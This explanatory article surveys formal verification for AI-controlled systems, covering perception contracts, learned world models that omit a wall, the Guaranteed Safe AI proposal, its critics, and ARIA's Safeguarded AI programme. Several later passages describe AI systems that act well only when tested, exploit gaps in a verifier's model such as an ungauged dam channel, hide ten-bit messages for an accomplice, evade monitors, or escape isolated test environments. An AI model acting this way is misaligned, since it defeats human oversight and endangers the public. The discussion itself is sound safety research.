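The car heading for a wall needs 25 metres to stop and travels 2 metres between checks, so with exact measurements it has to brake at the first one under 27 metres. If the contract allows the camera's estimate to be wrong by up to 3 metres either way, the controller can brake as soon as the estimate is under 30 metres. Once the car is closer than 27 metres, the estimate is certain to be under 30, and the first check after that point happens while the car is still at least 25 metres away. This proves the controller correct under the contract without any reasoning about images. Only tests can settle the conformance question of whether the software's error stays within 3 metres in fog.

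The proof assumes that the bound holds, like a proof with a disturbance bound δ. According to Miao and colleagues, researchers have used contracts to verify a lane-keeping car, a drone that lands itself and drones flying in formation. For the car, a program checked correctness, and the researchers checked conformance against recorded data.

Miao and colleagues use a contract to correct perception while the car is driving. Their method works back from the estimated distance to the true distances that the contract allows. If the contract allows an error of up to 3 metres, an estimate of 30 metres means that the true distance is between 27 and 33. The method passes the riskiest of these, 27, to a controller designed for exact measurements. They prove that this keeps the car safe as long as the perception software conforms to the contract.

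Nobody could write down the errors of the learned software, so a second network was trained to predict the range of true states behind each estimate. The second network learned this bound from about 5,000 examples collected during three hours of simulated driving in 20 kinds of weather.

Miao and colleagues tested the method in CARLA on 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. The car was safe in all of them with exact measurements, but with the camera software it was safe only in the nine with clear weather. In the other 45 it hit the car ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe and lengthened the journeys by 2.8 per cent on average. In the remaining 12, they found that the true state had fallen outside the predicted range, so the theorem did not apply.

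On test data the range contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. If errors in successive images were independent, only about 40 per cent of ten-image sequences would contain no errors. One bad estimate need not cause a crash, but this error rate is far higher than those in a safety case for an airliner.

The theorem also requires any command that keeps the riskiest state safe to keep the less risky ones safe too. This is plausible for distance, because braking that is hard enough at 27 metres is also hard enough at 33. It is less plausible for lane position, because a car close to the left edge has to steer right, and the same steering takes a car close to the right edge off the road. If the camera can't tell the two positions apart, picking one as the riskiest doesn't help. Miao and colleagues chose their measure of risk by trial and error to meet this condition.

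### A wall that the model leaves out

World models, which predict how an environment changes in response to actions, can also replace the equations of motion. A world model may be a network that generates video or, as in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), a program that a language model writes from a description and some recorded runs. Testers accept the program if it correctly predicts every step of those runs. Aguilar Martín examined what this test can miss.

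His simplest example is a cart on a straight track. It starts near position 0. There is a small reward on the left and a larger one on the right, but a wall blocks the way to the larger one, and the cart stops dead when it hits the wall. A model without the wall predicts every step perfectly until the cart touches it. If each random run has a probability r of touching the wall, and the runs are independent, then the probability that none of N runs does so is

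(1 − r)ᴺ.

With the usual 40 runs, this gives the following:

| Position of the wall | Random runs that touch it | Chance that 40 runs all miss it | Planned runs that touch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% | 20 of 20 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 20 of 20 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 20 of 20 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 20 of 20 |

The formula is elementary probability, and the 3/n limit comes from the same reasoning. The last column is more important. A planner tries out many sequences of commands in the model, carries out the first command of the best sequence and then plans again. If the model lacks the wall, the planner always calculates that the larger reward is within reach, so it drives the cart into the wall and keeps pushing until the run ends. With the wall at position 8, this planner earned 0.02 on average, compared with 17.8 for the same planner with a correct model.

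Random runs are not exchangeable with planned ones. The planner heads for places where the model predicts the best outcomes, and an error in the model can make a place look better than it is. A good score on random runs is therefore weak evidence that the model will do well once a planner optimises against it.

Stricter tolerances don't make the test more likely to find the wall. Aguilar Martín varied the permitted error from 10⁻⁹ to 0.3, and the test missed the wall just as often, because the model is exact everywhere else. With the wall at position 8, another 40 acceptance runs lower the chance of missing it from 63 to 40 per cent, and about 260 runs in total would lower it to 5 per cent. But a tester can work out how many runs are needed only if she knows how rarely random runs touch the wall, which she doesn't know for a wall that nobody has thought of.

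Errors are easier to find than in this example when both the model and the real system are smooth. Suppose that neither the model's prediction nor the true value changes by more than 5 per unit of distance. The gap between them then changes by at most 10 per unit, so if the error is 4 at one point, some error remains at every point less than 0.4 away, and random runs can detect it anywhere in that region. Aguilar Martín proves a general version of this argument. It doesn't apply to a wall, because the cart's speed drops to zero at once when it hits.

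He also had two versions of GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, write the programs, giving them a description that left out the wall. In 20 independent sets of recorded runs in which no run had touched the wall, the resulting program passed the test but left out the wall, and the planner using it went straight into the wall. The recordings fit a world with a wall as well as one without, so no learner could have done better from them alone.

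When the recordings did include contacts, the results depended on the shape of the obstacle. For the cart, and for a pendulum with a stop, the models wrote the exact missing rule in 105 of 111 attempts. Four of the failures were pendulum programs that added a nonexistent second stop on the other side, which could not be ruled out from the recordings. For obstacles that occupy an area in a plane, the models never found the rule in 156 attempts. In one version of the experiment, a conventional fitting method written in three lines of code found the region from every set of recordings, while the language model found it from none, so missing evidence can't explain the model's failure.

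The evidence comes from three small simulated systems, with only spot checks of language models from other companies, and the results depend on the planner. A second planner, which did not search far enough to find the imaginary reward, lost almost nothing. Aguilar Martín also tried a planner that marks places where a prediction has failed and avoids planning through them, much as a runtime monitor would. A single contact was enough for the cart and the pendulum, but with circular obstacles the planner failed in 7 of 20 runs at the hardest setting. It also has to make contact before it can learn, which is unacceptable for an aircraft.

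### What hand-written equations leave out

The wall was missing because a person left it out of the description, which isn't a fault of learning, since someone writing the equations by hand could have done the same. When the description included the wall, all 40 programs were exact. When it didn't, but the recordings showed contacts, the language model usually added the wall. A hand-written model has no such correction, because its equations don't change when the data contradict them.

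Learned models can also describe things for which engineers have no usable equation, most clearly camera images. Geng and colleagues note that bounds on images derived from geometry work for runways and marked lanes but struggle in less orderly places. For the landing drone, a network that had learned how air from the rotors pushes the drone up improved landings on flat ground, but not next to a slope missing from the training data. Without the learned model, engineers would have to allow for a wider disturbance in both cases.

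There is also a practical argument for learned world models. In *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford policy brief, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) point out that specialists take a long time to build a conventional simulation of a factory or a city district, while a model that learns from data is quicker to make and update. They add that simulation is often the only practical way to test rare and dangerous situations on a large scale. The brief discloses that Fei-Fei Li, a co-author, runs World Labs, a company that builds such models.

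### From simulation to the road

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system performs in a simulator and how it performs in the real world. Zhang, Wald and colleagues list some of its causes, including sensor noise, lighting, weather, worn parts and people who behave unexpectedly. The gap is a model–plant mismatch in which the simulator is the model. A learned simulator can also generate a world that looks convincing even where its physics is wrong. For example, a generated video of flowing water may violate the laws of physics without any viewer noticing.

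The gap is harder to see when the same learned model is used to both train and test a system. Zhang, Wald and colleagues give the example of a model that understates how easily cars skid in rain. A car trained in it learns to drive too fast, then scores well because the test contains the same mistake. A proof inside the model could likewise show, correctly, that the car always stops in time on the model's wet road, where the tyres grip better than on a real one.

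More tests in the same model can't reveal this, and developers' benchmarks aren't designed to. Zhang, Wald and colleagues report that earlier benchmarks for generated video measure how good and how smooth it looks. Newer ones test some understanding of physics, but leading models still break basic physical rules, and a high score can hide these failures. They conclude that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for assessing a world model in safety-critical use. Until better methods exist, they want current safety rules to keep requiring rigorous field tests, and they want monitoring and incident reports after deployment.

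Zhang, Wald and colleagues also want independent evaluators to define the test conditions as well as run the tests. The most useful simulator for a self-driving shuttle is often the manufacturer's own, because it contains confidential details of the sensors and of known faults. A city that buys the shuttle may then be unable to tell whether it is robust or does well only under conditions the manufacturer chose.

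Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* turns the brief's ideas into principles for contracts, audits and investigations. Under these principles, anyone deploying a system that was trained, tested or guided in a learned environment must first show that the environment is valid for that use. The system must also be validated in the real world and behave safely in conditions that the environment omits or misrepresents. Developers must measure where the environment stops being reliable and keep time-stamped records of what the system perceived, inferred and did, so that investigators can trace an accident to its source.

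The principles don't specify how much evidence is enough. Their hardest requirement to meet is safe behaviour in conditions the environment omits, because nobody can test that inside the environment. Engineers can meet it only with something that doesn't depend on the environment, such as a runtime monitor and a fallback controller.

Designing even a monitor requires knowing what the safety argument assumed. Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that learned models are usually good at predicting what is likely, but often leave out operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and causes. A model may have learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but to decide whether a car may keep driving as fog thickens, an engineer needs to know how its braking distance, sensors and margin change with visibility. The formula for following distance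 would include a stated limit for each of these, whereas with a learned model somebody has to find the limits by experiment and then check during every journey that the car is still within them.

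## Proposals to certify general AI systems against a model of the world

Each certified machine so far has one job, such as keeping two aircraft apart. Some researchers want similar guarantees for general AI systems, which can write software, plan experiments or schedule power stations on request. Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out the idea in detail in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024).

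Proponents of certification argue that testing alone can't provide enough assurance of safety. ChatGPT went through months of tests before its release, and users found ways round its safeguards within a day. A capable system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

### World model, specification and verifier

In their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee, which depends on three components:

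- The world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI proposes a plan rather than acting on the world directly, and the plan goes ahead only if the verifier approves it. The AI can remain a neural network that nobody understands, because the proof is about its output and not its billions of weights. The Simplex architecture treats its complex controller the same way.

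Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formal version. Let π be the AI's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, and m the world model. The specification φ assigns the pair a number φ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an accident. The verifier calculates or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. Since m is one of the inputs, the same AI can pass with one world model and fail with another. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is relative to the world model.

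The definition also requires the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification, and to be conservative where possible. This is the adequacy assumption. A system whose model omits a relevant effect is not guaranteed safe under this definition, even if its proof is correct.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades world models from 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10, according to how much safety each would provide if researchers managed to build it. The table gives some of the levels.

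| Component | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1: a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect, with probabilities, that experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | 2: plain-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | 3: handwritten formulas for a few limited properties | 7: a complete formal account of everything people might want |
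| Verifier | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every possible input if it ran for ever | 9: a proof, or a limit that the probability of failure certainly doesn't exceed |

On these scales, the theorems about ACAS X have a specification at level 3 and a verifier at level 9.

AI can help most safely with the proofs, because world models and specifications have no equivalent of a proof checker. Finding a proof is hard, but a few hundred lines of code can check one, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

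### Uncertainty with and without probabilities

Suppose an AI decides how much spare capacity a power grid keeps. Records show that a generator fails on 1 per cent of days. A new factory may also switch on its furnaces. That depends on the manager's decisions, and nobody has any records of them. The spare capacity can cover either event but not both.

An engineer who guesses that the furnaces will run on one day in ten, independently of the generator, calculates a blackout risk of 0.1 per cent, but that figure depends on the guess being right. Dalrymple and colleagues would instead leave the manager's decision open, as hybrid systems do with the behaviour of the car in front, and have the verifier check both possibilities. The risk is 1 per cent if the furnaces are on and zero if they are off, so it is at most 1 per cent whatever the manager does. If the records show only that the generator's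 failure rate is between 0.5 and 2 per cent, the model includes the whole range and the risk is at most 2 per cent.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both readable and highly accurate, so they recommend treating human behaviour as a source of Knightian uncertainty, the economists' term for uncertainty without known probabilities.

The model as a whole may also be wrong, and they give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan with a safety proof for n steps is safe with probability at least

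(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in a thousand, this is 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. The formula holds only if the risk of an error at each step is at most ε given that the model has been right so far. If ε is only the overall error rate at each step, the errors could all occur in different runs. The lower bound is then 1 − nε, which is zero for 1,000 steps.

### The claim that only proof will do

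Tegmark and Omohundro had made a stronger claim a year earlier in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), subtitled "The Only Path to Controllable AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means an AI that can do any task as well as a human expert. Omohundro restated the argument in a forum comment, writing that powerful AIs are likely to find and exploit every vulnerability, so a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, like the sale of medicines that lack them.

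Their design starts with hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of chips. Sensors, memory and processors would each come with a proof based on physics, and would reveal any tampering, for example by erasing their secret keys. Engineers would combine these parts into larger systems whose proofs build on those of the parts. Possible products include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a given area or after a given date.

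Omohundro's argument supports the view that proof is necessary, but it doesn't show that proof is sufficient, because an AI that finds every vulnerability would also find those that come from a false premise in the proof.

A buyer also needs to know that the proof applies to her machine. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), a forum post, asks how she could tell that the circuits match those in the proof and contain no backdoor. He thinks this would take intensive and continuous inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to allow. Nora Ammann, one of the 17, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggesting that cryptography could link each certificate to its machine, but she acknowledges that people would still have to trust the hardware.

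### Whether the world is too complex

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, as Smith and Fetzer argued in the 1980s. His example is the Perseverance rover. Engineers formally verified its landing software before it landed on Mars in 2021, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

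Certifying general AI would require much larger models of the world. Dickson argues that a computer would have to simulate a new virus in a human body for years to predict whether it will harm people. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell. The human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proofs would require about "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

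Ammann replies that a crude model can be adequate. She argues that a virus can't infect people if none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. Researchers would have to model the contact between each viral protein and each protein on the cell's surface, but not a whole body. This test would also reject some harmless things, including useful gene therapies. It covers only infection, and Dickson notes that a DNA sequence can do harm in other ways.

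Omohundro leaves biology out of the proof. A safety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. In Zave and Jackson's terms, this narrower requirement R needs less domain knowledge K. The board is responsible for knowing which sequences are dangerous, and its members can make mistakes.

Dalrymple and colleagues have two further replies. One is that an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably only if the world is predictable enough to plan in, so a world too complex to model would also be safe from the most dangerous AIs. This doesn't settle the matter, because an AI needs to predict only what its own plan will do, perhaps with a network that nobody can interpret. The verifier's model has to cover every plan the AI might propose, and people have to be able to audit that model.

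Their other reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Smith saw the same benefit in program proofs, but making the assumptions explicit doesn't make them true.

### Whether anyone can measure the starting point

A simulation also needs data on the initial state of the system it models. Dickson points to a Google project that mapped a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

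Ammann answers that this matters only for models that make exact predictions. A model that predicts a range of outcomes can start from a range of initial states, as reachability calculations do. But if errors double every day, as they might in a chaotic system, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a useful forecast by only ten days, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. Ammann therefore recommends the approach for fields where the science is well established and chaos doesn't dominate.

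Dickson expects guarantees to cover only short periods, and Ammann thinks that short periods can be enough. She describes a variant of the Simplex architecture in which the verifier checks the AI's plan only two steps ahead. It must prove that during those steps the system will stay in a state from which a simple backup controller can restore safety. If it can't prove this, the backup takes over.

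Relying on a backup controller works for a power grid if the controller can always return the grid to a stable state within minutes. But a backup can't reverse some actions. For example, no controller can retrieve dangerous information once an AI has published it, so the proof has to cover everything that people might later do with it.

### A system that looks for errors in the model

Even a model that is nearly always right may not be good enough to certify a capable AI. Tests show how often the model is wrong about typical actions, but the AI may choose the rare actions that the model gets wrong.

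This can happen without any intention. Suppose a program chooses the route for a drone that has the largest predicted clearance from obstacles. All the routes actually have the same clearance, and the prediction for each is wrong by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of one metre. The program then tends to choose the route with the most flattering error:

| Routes the program compares | Average overestimate for the route it chooses |
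|---|---|
| 1 | 0 metres |
| 10 | 1.5 metres |
| 100 | 2.5 metres |
| 1,000 | 3.2 metres |

The model is equally good in every row, and only the search becomes more thorough. The planner that drove Aguilar Martín's cart into a wall missing from its model failed for the same reason.

A system that predicts the world more accurately than the verifier's model could also exploit the model's errors deliberately. Suppose an AI is rewarded for releasing more water from a dam, and the specification forbids flooding at three gauges downstream. If the model leaves out a side channel, the AI can send the water down it and flood a village that has no gauge, and the verifier would approve the plan. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar problem with specifications. A measure that normally tracks harm may stop tracking it once a system optimises against it, so specifications for strong planners have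 to be very accurate.

Assumptions about laboratories can fail too. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had reached outside organisations' systems from environments that were supposed to be isolated. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that such incidents increased pressure on governments to regulate AI.

The best answer to this objection is a model that includes everything the world can do, because then no plan the AI finds can be safe in the model and dangerous in reality, however hard it searches. But this makes the evidence for the model much harder to collect. For an ordinary machine, departures from the model only need to be rare, and engineers can estimate how rare from records. If an AI is looking for departures, it matters whether any are within its reach. A failure rate measured while nobody was looking for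 failures is weak evidence about that, so the ε in (1 − ε)ⁿ can't simply come from past data.

Ammann intends the approach only for AI systems that are too dangerous to interact with directly but can't yet discover new physical principles by computation alone. More capable systems might act through effects that nobody has modeled.

She also considers an AI that hides messages in its answers. Suppose that 1,024 different delivery schedules all meet the specification. The AI can convey 10 bits of information by choosing one of them, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and over many days this could add up to instructions for an accomplice. If the verifier also requires a proof that the answer is the only correct one, the AI can only give it or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. Readers of her post objected that an AI might also send signals through the time it takes to answer, and that few valuable tasks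 may have a single correct answer that a computer can verify.

Ammann's proposal and the one by Dalrymple and colleagues would both add a runtime monitor and a backup controller. The guarantee depends on the model, so it makes sense to keep checking the model. One critic, who had attended the workshop where the group drafted the paper, commented that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee, but that is true only of an unconditional one. A monitor is less reliable against an AI that looks for errors in the model, however, because the AI may find one that produces no unusual measurements until the damage is done.

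### Models that forbid too much

The same critic finds it absurd to claim that anyone can build a model that is certain to include everything and still permits something useful. For example, if the model used to verify a medical chatbot allows people to react to an answer in any way, including the most harmful, the verifier has to reject every answer. It might even have to reject silence, since a patient can come to harm without advice.

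Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), suggests specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing. An AI that stays silent then passes, but every answer still fails as long as the model allows any answer to provoke the worst reaction. The verifier can approve an answer only if its model rules out some reactions, and that model can be wrong about how people react. Makers of driverless cars also have to choose what to rule out when they decide how hard the car in front might brake.

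Ammann doesn't dispute this for chatbots. She writes that natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety, and that the approach is also a poor fit for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for tasks such as managing power grids and supply chains, where a model needs to include only what matters to the specification. Her example of such a simplification is a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot, trained in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat by three extra springs. This was good enough for the robot to beat most people. She notes that nobody has proved a limit on the simulation's error, so the example shows that a partial model can be useful but not that it can support a certificate.

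Somebody also has to decide which parts of the world the model should include. Suppose an AI schedules power stations, the specification requires a steady voltage, and the model includes generators, cables and demand. The AI can meet the specification by running a hydroelectric plant at full power all summer, which empties the reservoir that supplies a town with drinking water. The proof is correct and the grid is stable, but the engineers had assumed that the reservoir didn't matter. They can add it once they think of it. Narrow tasks require fewer things in the model, and grid engineers have had decades to learn what to include.

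Critics object that advocates cite narrow, well-understood tasks to show that their approach is feasible, but cite dangerous general AI to show that it is necessary. Ammann replies that each application can be narrow while the method for producing them is general. If many teams used the method to secure power grids, water supplies and software, a rogue AI or a criminal would have fewer targets. This is a reasonable case for the work, but it is more modest than Tegmark and Omohundro's claim, because the method would protect the things an AI might attack without certifying general AI systems themselves.

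### ARIA's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has put £59 million into these ideas. Its programme, also called Safeguarded AI, began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, and Ammann now directs it.

ARIA originally planned to build an AI that would produce solutions with proofs, and to show it working in the physical world. Its *Safeguarded AI* gives energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunication networks as example applications. ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million to ten teams for a first phase of applications and planned to spend £8.4 million on a second. It also set aside £18 million for an organisation to develop the machine learning.

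ARIA abandoned much of this plan in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought commercial AI models would soon have most of the abilities the programme had meant to develop, so ARIA cancelled the machine-learning competition and moved the money to tools for writing models and checking proofs.

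ARIA next dropped the second phase of physical applications and let the first-phase projects run to their scheduled end. It had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than an open chat service. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, faster progress disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann adds that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verifiers has become less likely, and that the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

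Its first domain is now cybersecurity. The thesis cites an American military research programme, HACMS, in which verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers, including attacks on a helicopter with a crew. Such proofs used to take a great deal of skilled labour, which AI could now reduce. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. In 2026 ARIA invited proposals, due by 1 July, from teams to build and verify security-critical components and from teams to attack them.

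ARIA gives urgency as its reason for the change, not the difficulty of modelling the physical world, but the new domain does need a smaller K. A proof about a firewall depends on the assumptions that the chip works and that attackers can reach it only through certain channels, but it needs no model of rivers, patients or drivers. Ammann hopes to return to physical systems as the tools improve, and one group of researchers is still looking for mathematical languages that can express both probabilities and Knightian uncertainty. For scientific models, of epidemics or the climate for example, the thesis suggests that verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness, which is close to what Smith recommended in 1985.

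The work reported so far is mostly preparatory. ARIA's page describes one application in detail, a project on supply chains for medicines led by the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses for the approach, which it is building and testing with industrial partners. In May 2026 the thesis still listed demonstrations on important real systems among the programme's aims, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.
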